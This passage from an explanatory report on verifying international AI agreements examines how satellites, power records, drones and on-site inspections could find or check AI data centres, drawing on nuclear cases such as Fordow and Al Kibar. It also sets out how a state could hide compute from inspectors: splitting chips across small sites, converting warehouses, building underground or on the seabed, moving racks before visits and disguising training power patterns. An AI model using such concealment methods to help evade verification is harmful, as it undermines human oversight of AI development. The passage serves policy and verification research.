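Both counts were of turbines on the site, whether running or not. Some of the 35 could have been spares or not yet connected. The exhaust from a working gas turbine is hot but usually hard to see in an ordinary photograph. A thermal camera can distinguish a hot exhaust stack from a cold one, so it can help show which turbines are running.

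### What thermal satellites add

Thermal satellites can detect small differences in temperature because a surface radiates more strongly as it gets warmer, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature:

Radiated power ∝ T⁴

A roof at 32°C (305 kelvin) gives off about 7% more radiation than a roof of the same material at 27°C (300 kelvin).

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises thermal imaging as a way for investors to find out when a data centre starts running. Each image covers 16 square kilometres, enough for a campus and its surroundings. SatVu says an analyst can see whether all or only part of a facility is active, and identify which substation units, generators and cooling units are under load. It also says a change in heat often appears days or weeks before an official announcement.

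SatVu's example is its image of the Rockdale bitcoin mine. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that HotSat-1, the company's first satellite, took the image before its camera failed. The image therefore shows what HotSat-1 could do and isn't a test of its successor, HotSat-2.

A single image of Rockdale also can't demonstrate SatVu's main claim, that it can detect when a site starts operating, because that requires images from before and after. A good test would cover many sites whose owners later released their electricity records. Analysts would write down their estimated start date for each site, then compare it with the records. SatVu's description of the service contains no such comparison.

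Some of SatVu's claims are too strong. It describes thermal monitoring as continuous and says that it works "regardless of weather", but thick cloud blocks thermal infrared as well as visible light, and one satellite can't watch every site continuously. Payload reports that SatVu eventually hopes to offer 20 visits a day with a constellation of satellites. Until then, a thermal image, like the Horinger images, shows only what was happening when the satellite passed.

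Thermal sensors measure the temperature of a building's exterior, and analysts infer from it that something inside is producing heat. A SatVu executive told Payload that high-resolution thermal images can show what is happening "underneath the structure", but they can show this only indirectly. Good insulation reduces the heat that reaches the exterior, and afternoon sun can heat an empty warehouse's roof enough to make it look active.

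Night images avoid most of the sun's effect, especially if the analyst compares the suspected building with an ordinary one nearby. Horinger would be a good place to try this because its North zone has almost the same buildings as the other two zones but far less cooling equipment. The analyst could look for a consistent temperature difference between the zones. The analyst could also compare Building 2 before and after it starts running, a rare chance to test the method on a Chinese AI data centre.

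Resolution limits the detail these comparisons can reveal. At 3.5 m, one pixel covers about 12 square metres, so a one-square-metre exhaust 20°C warmer than its surroundings would raise the pixel's average temperature by only about 1.6°C (20 ÷ 12.25). A row of chillers would be much easier to detect than one small fan, and an analyst could easily overlook a few active units at the edge of a large roof.

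Drones fly much closer, so the thermal images that Epoch AI sometimes gets from them can show more detail. But someone has to get a drone near the site, which is much more practical in Texas than in a country whose government doesn't want the site examined.

### From heat to power and purpose

The temperature of the cooling equipment isn't a direct measure of how many megawatts the site is using. A cooling tower gets rid of much of its heat by evaporation, so it can remove far more heat than a chiller without looking hotter. Wind and humidity also affect the reading.

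SatVu says that a site's heat changes with workload, grid demand and efficiency, and suggests that a campus running hotter than others may be less efficient. An analyst can't tell why a campus is warmer without other information. Thermal images are therefore better for deciding whether a known piece of equipment is on than for measuring how much power the whole site uses. An accurate measurement would need a meter on the site, or at least enough metered examples to calibrate the images.

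After SatVu's HotSat-1 satellite launched in the summer of 2023, Stanford faculty and students combined its thermal images with optical images and other open sources to look for signs of nuclear weapons work. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) reports that they confirmed a dormant North Korean reactor was "now likely operational". This is encouraging for checking whether a known facility has started running.

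Heat from a known reactor is already strong evidence of the activity an inspector cares about. But when a large hall produces heat, the inspector still has to find out what the electricity is for, because an AI data centre as large as the Rockdale mine could have much the same pattern of heat.

Even at a confirmed AI site, heat doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. Epoch AI notes that a facility can run many workloads at once, or divide its capacity among several users. Agreements between AI companies and the owners who rent them chips are often secret. An owner could truthfully declare that a site is running and still misstate who is using it or for what.

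Repeated thermal images might help show whether a site is training models or serving users. Demand from users often rises and falls over the day, while a large training run can use roughly the same amount of power for weeks, apart from interruptions. A satellite operator with 20 visits a day might see some of that difference. But cryptocurrency mines can also run steadily, and a company can train models at night on chips that serve users during the day. If an agreement restricted training but allowed other uses, an inspectorate would need evidence from the computers or the people running them.

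## What imagery misses

A search can fail even when an analyst has a sharp, recent and cloudless image of the right place. The site may be too small to stand out, or it may be in a building that seems to have another use. Its owner may have spread the chips over many addresses, or put them underground or on the seabed. Sometimes all the equipment is visible but nobody recognises it.

Nobody knows how often imagery misses hidden AI sites, because there is no known blind test in which analysts searched for such sites when only the organisers knew the locations. Every miss rate for these sites, including the ratings below, is therefore an estimate.

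### Too small to stand out

Smaller sites lack the equipment that makes larger ones look unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellites, aircraft and power monitoring as ways of finding sites of four sizes, both when the owner tries to hide the site and when the owner does not. Satellites need no permission from the suspected state, while aircraft need access to its airspace and power monitoring needs the cooperation of its electricity utilities.

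| Method | Access needed | Is the owner hiding the site? | 100,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 100 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | None | No | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Satellites | None | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Airspace | No | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Airspace | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
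| Power monitoring | Utilities | No | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
| Power monitoring | Utilities | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Koopmanschap and Barten based these ratings on equipment specifications, building surveys and one classifier test, and did not try the methods on hidden sites. "Fails" is also blunter than their wording, since they write only that nobody can rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

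Cooling equipment explains most of the pattern for satellites. A site with 10,000 H100e must remove about 10 MW of heat, and it uses cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above roughly 5 to 10 MW. The hall needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small hall looks out of place.

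That still leaves many candidates. The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, most of them small, and 3% of the total would be well over 100,000. Few of those would have enough cooling towers to remove 10 MW of heat, but an analyst would have to measure the towers to know which ones do.

Manufacturers' standard designs for 1,000 H100e use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. Buildings with central chillers account for 19% of American commercial floor space, so a chiller on a medium-sized building attracts no attention. A few packaged air-conditioning units are enough to cool 100 H100e, and 43% of American commercial buildings have such units.

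Aircraft and drones do slightly better at 1,000 H100e because they can take pictures from the side with a resolution of a few centimetres. But these pictures still show only the outside of the building, and the states best able to build a large hidden site are also among the best able to keep aircraft away from it.

Unlike imagery, power records would show whether a building's electricity demand is high and nearly flat, as a data centre's is, or much lower at night, as in most commercial buildings. At 10 MW, this pattern narrows the search considerably. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023, with 70% confidence, that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and thought this was probably an undercount. An investigator would also have to sort through smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency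 mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. That still leaves hundreds or thousands of customers to check, but far fewer than if the search covered every large building. At 100 kW, there are millions of comparable customers.

### Where the 10 MW figure comes from

The claim that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW combines a measurement with a judgement. The measurement is Joshua Clymer's classifier test, in which the program recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many larger sites were in the sample, and the strength of the result depends heavily on that number. If a classifier recognises all of *N* sites, the highest miss rate *m* that is still reasonably compatible with the result satisfies

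(1 − *m*)ᴺ = 0.05

With 20 sites, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%. With 100, it could be no more than about 3%.

The largest site that the classifier missed had a capacity of 3.2 MW, and the sample apparently contained no sites between that and 10 MW. The test therefore can't show where in that range detection starts to fail. Choosing 10 MW as the boundary was a judgement, though a sensible one, because cooling towers become uncommon at about that size.

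The classifier may also perform worse in countries where the buildings look different. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure depends on this one analysis, that a greater effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research doesn't reflect. The figure is best used as a rough guide to what outsiders can find when nobody is hiding anything. As chips become more efficient, a 10 MW site will hold more compute.

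A blind test would give a much better estimate of sensitivity. Organisers could ask data centre owners for the confidential locations of sites that had never been in the news, mix them with ordinary buildings, and have analysts search the whole area. The test would need a fairly large sample. If analysts found 24 of 30 sites, the measured sensitivity would be 80%, with a 95% interval of about 61% to 92%. The owners would also be volunteers with nothing to hide from the organisers, so the test would probably overstate how well analysts could find sites that a government was trying to hide.

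### Inside an ordinary building

A site well above 10 MW could still escape notice inside a factory or warehouse with an obvious reason to be there. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* treats this as an easier way to hide undeclared compute than building underground or on the seabed. Equipment deliveries and staff movements look normal, and there may be very little construction to photograph.

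High-resolution images from before and after a warehouse is converted into a data center might still show the added cooling and power equipment. Comparing them is easy for one suspected building but impractical for every warehouse in a country, so analysts first need a reason to suspect a particular building.

Thermal images could help check a shorter list of buildings. A warehouse that closes in the evening should cool down overnight, while the vents of a hall full of servers should stay warm. But a converted building might have far less equipment outside than the Rockdale bitcoin mine that SatVu photographed, and a factory with a night shift would also stay warm.

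Traffic is another clue because a data centre takes in very little material for the power it uses. A steelworks needs a constant supply of ore or scrap and sends out steel. If a supposed steelworks drew 50 MW but hardly any lorries visited it, an inspector should ask why. Lorries are only a few pixels long in daily images with a resolution of 3 to 5 m, so counting them would require repeated images at a finer resolution or a camera on a nearby road.

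Utility records might give the first sign of undeclared compute. A building can look ordinary but use far too much electricity for its supposed business, so Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining power records with imagery. The records don't cover electricity that a site generates for itself, and some American data centres already generate their own for legitimate reasons. But a site that does this usually needs fuel deliveries or a pipeline, as well as turbines or engines. Outsiders may be able to count the turbines or engines, as they did at Colossus.

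### Split over many sites

An owner who needs 100,000 H100e could spread them across a hundred sites of 1,000 each, all too small to identify by satellite.

Splitting the compute gives inspectors more chances to find something, however. Suppose they have a 5% chance of finding each site, and that the chances are independent. The probability that they find at least one of the hundred is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

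Verifiers would almost certainly discover a violation, but on average they would find only five sites, or 5% of the compute. How much this helped would depend on whether these led to the others, for example through invoices, network connections or staff who had worked at several sites.

The chances of detecting each site are unlikely to be independent, because the owner would probably use similar buildings and equipment at every site. If satellites can't distinguish one site from a small office with air conditioning, they can't distinguish the other 99 either, and the overall chance of finding any by satellite would stay close to zero however many there were.

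Whistleblowers are more likely than imagery to reveal such a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a secret training run divided into tens of thousands of small installations, each of which technicians would have to visit. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advocates an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.) Any of these technicians could report the operation, and the proposed treaty would reward and protect those who did. The argument is weaker for a network of fewer, larger sites, because a hundred sites of 1,000 H100e each would need a much smaller staff, and a government could choose people it trusted.

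Communications might provide another sign. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates. In a single data centre, that traffic stays on the internal network, where Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders are unlikely to detect it. If the chips are in different towns, some of it must travel between them, and an intelligence agency might notice a regular flow of data between otherwise unremarkable buildings. But newer training methods need much less communication, and encrypted traffic could belong to almost any business.

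Inspectors could also try to trace the chips themselves through sales and production records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips if they cooperated. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million chips, so the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000, enough to fill 300 sites with 1,000 chips each.

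### Underground

Construction is usually the best time to detect an underground site, because the builders have to remove rock. Satellites can photograph tunnel entrances, access roads and piles of spoil. A large excavation may also cause the ground above it to sink, and radar satellites can measure small changes in ground height by comparing echoes from repeated passes. Neither method reveals what the space is for. Scher and Thiergart note that ways of detecting underground construction may not, on their own, distinguish a data centre from other underground facilities.

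After construction, the need for power and cooling gives analysts something else to look for. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. If outside air carried away all that heat and warmed by 15°C on its way through the site, the flow would have to be

130,000,000 W ÷ (1.2 kg/m³ × 1,005 J/kg°C × 15°C) ≈ 7,200 m³ per second

At 10 m per second, this air would need openings totalling about 720 square metres. Evaporating water could remove the same heat with much less air, but would use about 4,600 tonnes of water a day. A thermal camera might detect warm exhaust from either system, and sharp optical images might show the vents, pumps or cooling towers.

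Undeclared compute also needs a source of electricity. Analysts can look for new power lines and substations, or check utility records if they have access. Scher and Thiergart caution that a state might generate the power covertly, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts. Only a few states could obtain such a reactor, and they would also have to dispose of its heat.

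Instruments on the ground can detect vibrations from fans and compressors that no camera could capture. But they have to be close to the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country.

Iran's Fordow uranium enrichment plant, built into a mountain near Qom, shows how an underground site can be visible for years without becoming public knowledge. On 21 September 2009, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in a letter that it was building a new enrichment plant. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced the plant's existence, and American officials said their intelligence agencies had been following it for years.

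Iran told the IAEA that work at Fordow had begun in the second half of 2007. Commercial satellite images the agency later obtained showed construction there between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006 onward. Anyone with the money could have bought these images before the site became public, but they would have needed to know which mountain to look at and why its tunnels mattered.

Two lessons from Fordow apply to data centres. Archived images can contradict an owner's account of when construction began, even if nobody looked at them at the time. Intelligence services can also know about a hidden site long before the public does, so the lack of a public report is weak evidence that nobody has found one.

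Once running, an underground data centre with 100,000 H100s should be easier to detect than Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow. Iran designed Fordow for about 3,000 centrifuges, which use a tiny fraction of the power of that many H100s, so the data centre would need far more equipment to bring in electricity and carry away heat. Smaller data centres are harder to detect this way, and an underground hall with 1,000 H100 equivalents might need little more power than an ordinary mine.

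### Under water

An underwater data centre houses its servers in sealed capsules on the seabed, and a cable to the shore carries electricity and data. Seawater cools the servers, so the site has no cooling towers or chillers for a satellite to photograph. Microsoft tested the idea off Orkney between 2018 and 2020 with a single capsule that held 864 servers and drew 240 kW. The Chinese company Highlander now operates commercial capsules off Hainan.

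*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* considers whether a state could train a frontier model underwater with 100,000 H100e. Such a cluster would draw about 150 to 200 MW, at least 600 times as much as Microsoft's capsule. At 2 MW per capsule, it would need 75 to 100 capsules spread over roughly 2 to 9 hectares. No one has independently verified that much power in a fully submerged capsule. Power and cooling would be manageable, because submarine cables already carry far larger loads and cold seawater is plentiful.

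Maintenance would be the greatest difficulty for an underwater data center. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many wouldn't need a technician, but some common faults require someone to clean or reconnect a cable by hand. Microsoft's underwater servers failed at about an eighth of the rate of comparable servers on land, but nobody could repair the ones that failed until a ship raised their capsule.

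The study concludes that only a well-resourced state could manage such a project, that secrecy would add large costs and delays, and that the project would make sense only if secrecy mattered more than efficiency. This seems right for a large training run. A smaller cluster, or one used to answer users' questions that could tolerate more failed servers, would be less demanding but would provide less compute.

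Satellites would have little chance of detecting a working site's heat in most coastal waters. The warm water would mix with a large volume of moving seawater before it reached the surface, and the temperature change would usually be smaller than natural variation, which is about 0.3 to 0.5°C even in relatively stable seas. However, the study calculates that 150 MW of heat released into calm, sheltered water could warm the surface by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, when warm water tends to stay in a layer near the top.

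Thermal satellites have tracked warm water at sea before, but under much easier conditions. Researchers followed the plume from a South Korean nuclear power station for up to 100 km. The station had a capacity of about 5,900 MW and released its warm water in one place at the surface. HotSat-2 has a much finer resolution than the satellites they used, but its sensor covers only part of the infrared range and misses wavelengths needed to measure sea temperature accurately.

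Optical satellites can't see capsules 30 m or more below the surface, and radar barely penetrates seawater. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers, but the study estimates that they would have to be within about 5 to 20 km, which is usually inside the state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce similar sounds, so an inspector who heard the hum would still need a closer look. An underwater drone with sonar could map several hectares of seabed in a few passes, but it too would usually need the state's permission.

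The best opportunity to detect the site comes earlier, while the owner is building it. Only about 14 to 17 countries can design and build full-sized submarines, which require the same skill in making large pressure vessels as the site would. Of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships, perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the heavy cables that a large site would need. Analysts can watch the shipyards with optical satellites and track the ships through their identification signals. Radar images can reveal a ship that has stopped transmitting, a technique that already helps enforce sanctions and fishing rules.

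A small fleet of cable-laying ships is easier to watch than a country full of warehouses, but analysts would still have to work out what each ship was doing, because most underwater power cables serve wind farms or islands, or connect national grids. Tracking cable-laying would also miss any site whose cables were in place before monitoring started. Later visits by repair ships might be the most noticeable sign of such a site, because one that trains large models would need a lot of maintenance.

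### Photographed and not recognised

Some sites are missed even though they appear clearly in existing images. Searches like Epoch AI's usually start with a cue, such as a news report, so an archived image of a data hall that no journalist has mentioned may go unexamined.

This happened with a nuclear reactor at Al Kibar in eastern Syria. Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007, and neither government said publicly what it was. In October the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, searched commercial images and identified a large, square building near the Euphrates as the probable target. It noted that the building was about the same size as the one that housed North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. A few days later, the satellite company GeoEye released an archive image from 16 September 2003 that showed the building already standing.

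The image was therefore four years old before the public had a reason to look at it. It was sharp enough to show the building, but a square industrial hall in the desert meant little without a cue. After the bombing provided that cue, outside analysts found the site in only about seven weeks.

American intelligence agencies had looked at the building earlier and couldn't tell what it was. Officials said in an April 2008 briefing that reports of a joint project between Syria and North Korea had led them to search images of the region. When they found the building, its exterior was already complete, and it had no obvious cooling system, large power supply or ventilation. Photographs taken on the ground, including some from inside, convinced the agencies in 2007 that it was a reactor. The IAEA did not conclude until May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor.

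Al Kibar shows the risk of relying too heavily on the features that usually identify a data centre. A reactor also needs cooling, but no cooling equipment was visible there, so an analyst could reasonably have concluded that the building was not a reactor. An analyst could make the same mistake with Amazon's halls without visible fans. Recording such a building as "not a data centre" would be worse than recording it as "unknown", because nobody would go back to check.

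The case also suggests that inspectorates should save images of large buildings whose purpose they don't know. A picture taken before the roof goes on may be useful years later, when a defector or a customs record identifies the address. Storing existing images costs much less than searching for new sites.

A large data centre has features that should make it easier to find than Al Kibar. A single unusual building could hold Syria's whole reactor, which didn't need a large electricity supply, whereas a site with 100,000 H100e needs more than 100 MW. A state might also have several such sites, and once analysts recognised one, they could look for others with the same design, as Epoch AI did with Amazon's data centres.

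A cleared nuclear site is easier to identify than a cleared AI data centre. Syria removed the ruins at Al Kibar and put up a new building there, but IAEA inspectors still found particles of processed uranium when they visited in June 2008. AI chips leave no comparable residue. If an owner moved them before inspectors arrived, the remaining power and cooling equipment could show that the hall had been suitable for a data centre, but not which chips it had held.

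## What an inspection on site adds, and what it misses

Inspectors inside a data centre can read chips' serial numbers, measure rooms and attach meters to power cables. They can therefore answer questions that pictures leave open: which chips a hall contains, how many there are, whether the building has rooms the owner didn't mention and, to some extent, what the chips are doing. But inspectors learn only about the places they enter, and someone first has to decide where to send them.

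Proposals for inspecting AI data centres borrow heavily from nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adapts nuclear inspection methods to AI chips, to show what would be possible rather than to recommend a policy. Most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from nuclear sites, where the material is radioactive and easier to trace than a chip.

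### The right to enter

In a routine inspection, inspectors visit a declared site to check that the declaration is true. In a challenge inspection, they visit a place because someone suspects it contains something undeclared.

Iraq showed that routine inspections alone can miss a weapons programme. Before 1991, the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and checked its accounts of nuclear material, while Iraq worked on nuclear weapons at undeclared facilities, some of them close to buildings that inspectors visited. Baker writes that Iraq nearly succeeded. Iraq also planned to divert uranium from an inspected reactor, but cancelled the plan after bombing in the Gulf War destroyed other equipment the plan needed. Inspectors could therefore have accounted correctly for all the declared uranium and still have missed the weapons programme.

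Governments responded by negotiating the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that over half of the states without nuclear weapons have since adopted. These states must tell the IAEA about more of their nuclear activities and about other buildings on the same site as a nuclear facility. They also give inspectors access to almost any location in the country. An AI agreement would need a similar rule for whole campuses, because inspectors allowed into only the declared hall could not check the warehouse next door.

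The Additional Protocol limits access in ways that would hinder AI inspections more than nuclear ones. At a location the state hasn't declared, inspectors start by taking environmental samples, for example by wiping a cloth over a surface to collect particles. They can look around and use other instruments only if the samples don't resolve the question. Chips leave no telltale particles, so inspectors of an AI site would need the right to look inside from the start. A state may also say that it can't provide access, but it must then make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the inspectors at a neighbouring location or in some other way. Inspecting a neighbouring building would be a poor way to find out what a particular hall contained.

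### Choosing the site

If inspectors choose sites for routine inspections at random, owners can't know which sites are safe to cheat at. The number of visits matters too. Several arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia set annual quotas of 10 to 28 inspections. If an AI agreement covered the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database and allowed 28 visits a year, chosen at random, each site would have about a 29% chance of being visited in a given year. Inspectors could do better by visiting the largest sites more often, but that would do less to deter cheating at small sites.

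A random draw from a list of declared sites can never select an undeclared one. To find undeclared nuclear sites, the IAEA depends mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies. Baker counts four states where it investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities: Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq. In the first three, the investigations began mainly or entirely because of such tips. In Iraq, the IAEA was using special powers that the UN Security Council had granted after the Gulf War. The agency's ordinary procedures did not provide the main lead in any of the four.

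Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, classify inspections for hidden AI clusters as a supplementary method, partly because inspectors first need images or other information to identify a suspicious site. Scher and Thiergart rely on inspections much more, but mainly to check a register of chips at declared data centres. Baker and colleagues also favour tracking chips from the factory onward and checking their locations, so the two proposals are more similar than they seem. Neither team expects inspectors to find a well-hidden site on their own.

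Even when inspectors have a tip, politics may keep them from acting on it. The IAEA's older agreements allow "special inspections" of suspected sites, but governments generally consider these appropriate only when credible evidence of a violation already exists. The agency didn't carry one out even after the bombing of Al Kibar, and it later visited the site with Syria's agreement.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a member request a challenge inspection on another member's territory. No member is publicly known to have requested one in the convention's first 25 years. We can learn little from this about how well such an inspection would work. Requesting one amounts to a public accusation, and a government that turned out to be wrong would lose credibility. It might also have to reveal how it got its information. The right to inspect may have deterred some violations,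 but nobody can tell how many.

Inspectors use the IAEA's access rights under the Additional Protocol much more often, because doing so is politically easier. An AI agreement could make access easier still by having inspectors visit a few randomly chosen undeclared industrial buildings each year, so that a visit would no longer imply suspicion of the host. Random visits would find very few hidden sites, but they would make it easier to include a visit based on a tip without drawing attention to it.

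A visit can also clear a suspected site. In the late 1990s, the United States suspected that North Korea was building a secret underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation, an American team visited in May 1999 and found the tunnels empty. Further pictures of the tunnel entrances could hardly have shown this. The visit did not establish what North Korea had intended to put in the tunnels.

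A similar visit to a suspected AI site would be less conclusive if it also took months to arrange. The owner could have moved the chips by then and could say the hall was empty because they had not been delivered yet.

### Notice, delay and refusal

The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of an inspection. In states with an Additional Protocol, it can give two hours or less for some inspections at declared facilities.

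At 72 chips per rack, 5,000 undeclared AI chips would fill about 70 racks. A well-prepared crew might remove many of those racks in a day, but probably very few in two hours. The crew would leave gaps in the rows and unused power and cooling connections, so inspectors should record empty positions as well as chips.

A state can gain more time by disputing the inspectors' visas, equipment or route. It can also refuse entry altogether, but the inspectorate can then report the refusal. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council without proving that it is making weapons. Being unable to verify compliance can be enough, and refusals of access have led to such reports. In practice, though, Baker finds that the agency seems to reserve these reports for cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious violation.

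Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses to ambiguous evidence about AI compute. The verifier could ask for an explanation, investigate further, demand more intrusive checks, demand that the owner temporarily shut down a cluster, or impose partial penalties. This would help with honest misunderstandings, but a cheating state could delay its answers in the early steps until it finished a training run, so each step would need a deadline.

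### Arrival and the building's plans

When inspectors arrive, their first job is to stop anything from leaving unseen. Under some nuclear treaties, they may patrol the site's perimeter, stand at its exits and examine departing vehicles. Baker would also have them check items leaving any room the team hasn't yet inspected, so that staff can't move chips between rooms ahead of the count. A large campus has many doors, so a team of four could cover only a few while also inspecting the halls.

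The team then compares the building with its plans. The IAEA does this for nuclear facilities during and after construction, using visual checks, simple tools for measuring length, satellite images and sometimes instruments that can detect altered rooms or underground spaces.

Inspectors can look for hidden rooms by measuring a building and comparing the results with its plans. Suppose a data centre is 200 m long and 100 m wide on the outside, but the rooms and walls on its plans account for only 190 m of the length. The missing strip would cover 1,000 square metres. Since 10,000 H100e need a hall of about 2,000 square metres, the strip could hold roughly 5,000 H100e. Inspectors could also follow the cooling pipes and power cables, because a hidden room full of chips would need both.

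On-site inspection works best if the inspectors first visit while the walls are still open. An agreement signed in 2027 would apply to many finished buildings, where inspectors would depend more on the owner's drawings. They could also check the wrong building on the right campus, because a company may rent one hall in a building someone else owns, and a register may give the campus office's address. Before the visit, the inspectorate should mark the site's boundary on a dated overhead image and give the team the right to enter everything inside it.

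### Counting and identifying chips

Inspectors can settle the type of chip, often the largest unknown in an outside estimate, by looking at it.

In Scher and Thiergart's proposal, every owner reports the location of its AI chips to a central register. Inspectors choose registered chips at random, ask the operator to show them, and check their unique identifiers against the register. The identifiers must be hard to fake. An H100 contains a private cryptographic key that might help, but Scher and Thiergart are unsure whether it would withstand an attack by a capable state.

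Inspecting chips chosen from the register shows whether the declared chips are present, but not whether there are others. In the earlier example of a hall with 80,000 declared H100e and room for 100,000, every declared chip could be in its place while another 20,000 H100e ran undeclared in the same hall. To find the extra chips, inspectors have to choose positions in the hall at random and check whether any chips there appear in the register. Baker therefore proposes separate procedures for detecting missing chips and undeclared ones.

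Counting every rack would avoid sampling errors, and may be practical at a small site. Opening every server to identify every chip would take much longer, so inspectors would usually check a sample. If the owner has misreported a share *m* of the racks and inspectors check *n* at random, the chance that they miss all the misreported racks is

(1 − *m*)ⁿ

If 5% of the racks are misreported and the inspectors check 20 at random, the chance that they find nothing wrong is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

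| Share of racks misreported | Chance that 20 checks miss them all | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

The formula assumes a hall with many racks. If a hall had only 100 racks and five were misreported, 20 checks would miss all five about 32% of the time, because each correctly reported rack checked leaves fewer of them to choose from.

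The number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of racks that are misreported rather than on the size of the site. A given number of undeclared chips is therefore harder to find at a larger site, where it is a smaller share of the total. For example, 5,000 undeclared chips are 5% of a site with 100,000 chips and 0.5% of a site with a million. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, inspectors would need 59 checks at the first site and about 600 at the second. They should decide how many undeclared chips would matter and calculate the sample size from that, instead of using the same percentage everywhere.

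The calculation also assumes that inspectors always recognise a misreported rack when they check it. If they recognised only 80% of them, perhaps because some had convincing false labels, 20 checks would miss the violation 44% of the time (0.96²⁰). The sample must also cover the whole site, because inspectors who sample only the main hall will miss undeclared chips in a locked storeroom.

Even an honest operator will have some errors in its records, because technicians replace failed chips and the register may be a few days behind. Inspectors who find a wrong serial number would do better to ask for the repair record and check more racks nearby than to treat it as proof of cheating. If one error counted as proof, a large sample would nearly always lead to an accusation.

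### Reading the power and network equipment

Inspectors with access to the electrical room can read the transformer ratings and measure the current in the cables instead of inferring power from the fans on the roof. If they know how many chips there are, they can check whether the power use is consistent with that number.

Suppose a hall has 10,000 declared H100s, which need at most about 12.2 MW of IT power. If a meter on the computing equipment reads 17 MW, other equipment is drawing the remaining 4.8 MW, enough for about 3,900 more H100s. That equipment could be ordinary servers, but the inspectors would know to look for it.

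A normal reading is weaker evidence, because if the declared chips were running at 70% of full power, about 3,000 undeclared ones could run at full power without pushing the total above 12.2 MW. Baker and colleagues would make these easier to detect by comparing the readings with the work the operator says the chips are doing. The method might need a sensor for every chip to be precise. One sensor per rack would be far cheaper but less precise.

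Power readings might also help inspectors tell whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions, which they can't learn from pictures or a chip count. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors review an approved workload's code once while recording its power use. Later, they would only have to check that the power use still followed the same pattern.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a method that doesn't require access to the code. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Power use rises and falls with each cycle. It shouldn't have this steady rhythm when chips answer users' questions, because requests arrive and finish at different times. The researchers' program looks for the rhythm in readings from a single meter for the whole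 facility, and can follow it as it speeds up or slows down.

When the operator wasn't trying to hide training runs, the program detected at least 96% of them from five minutes of readings. It wrongly flagged 1% of the periods without a large training run. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, so an electricity bill or an hourly record wouldn't work.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, judging each of a day's 288 five-minute periods separately would produce about three false alarms a day. The researchers therefore combined the evidence from each day, which reduced false alarms to roughly one or two per thousand days of readings. They also simulated operators who tried to disguise their training. The most successful disguise they tested still left 87% of runs detectable within a day, and in a small experiment it nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result.

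All the power readings in these detection tests came from a computer simulation. The researchers based the training part on published measurements, but they designed the part for answering questions themselves and haven't checked it against real facilities. The 96% figure is a good reason to try the method at a real data centre, but it isn't yet an estimate of how often inspectors would succeed. Other regular workloads can produce a similar rhythm, including some legitimate ways of running finished models. If an agreement allowed small training runs, inspectors would also have to work out whether the rhythm came from a permitted run.

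Inspectors could also check network equipment, because a small group of chips can answer text questions with far less outside communication than a large training run needs. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a hall into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors could examine the cables and switches, and use cameras to make sure nobody changed them, without seeing any code. The slow connections would interfere with some permitted work, especially models that handle images or video, and a new training method that needed less communication could make the restriction ineffective.

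Inspectors can also interview the staff. A technician may know that a room is missing from the plans, and several people may find it hard to tell the same false story in detail. But the owner can choose who is on shift, and employees may be afraid to speak in front of an escort, so their silence is poor evidence that nothing is wrong. To address this, Baker and colleagues propose giving employees regular contact with verifiers and a way to report violations anonymously.

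### Between visits

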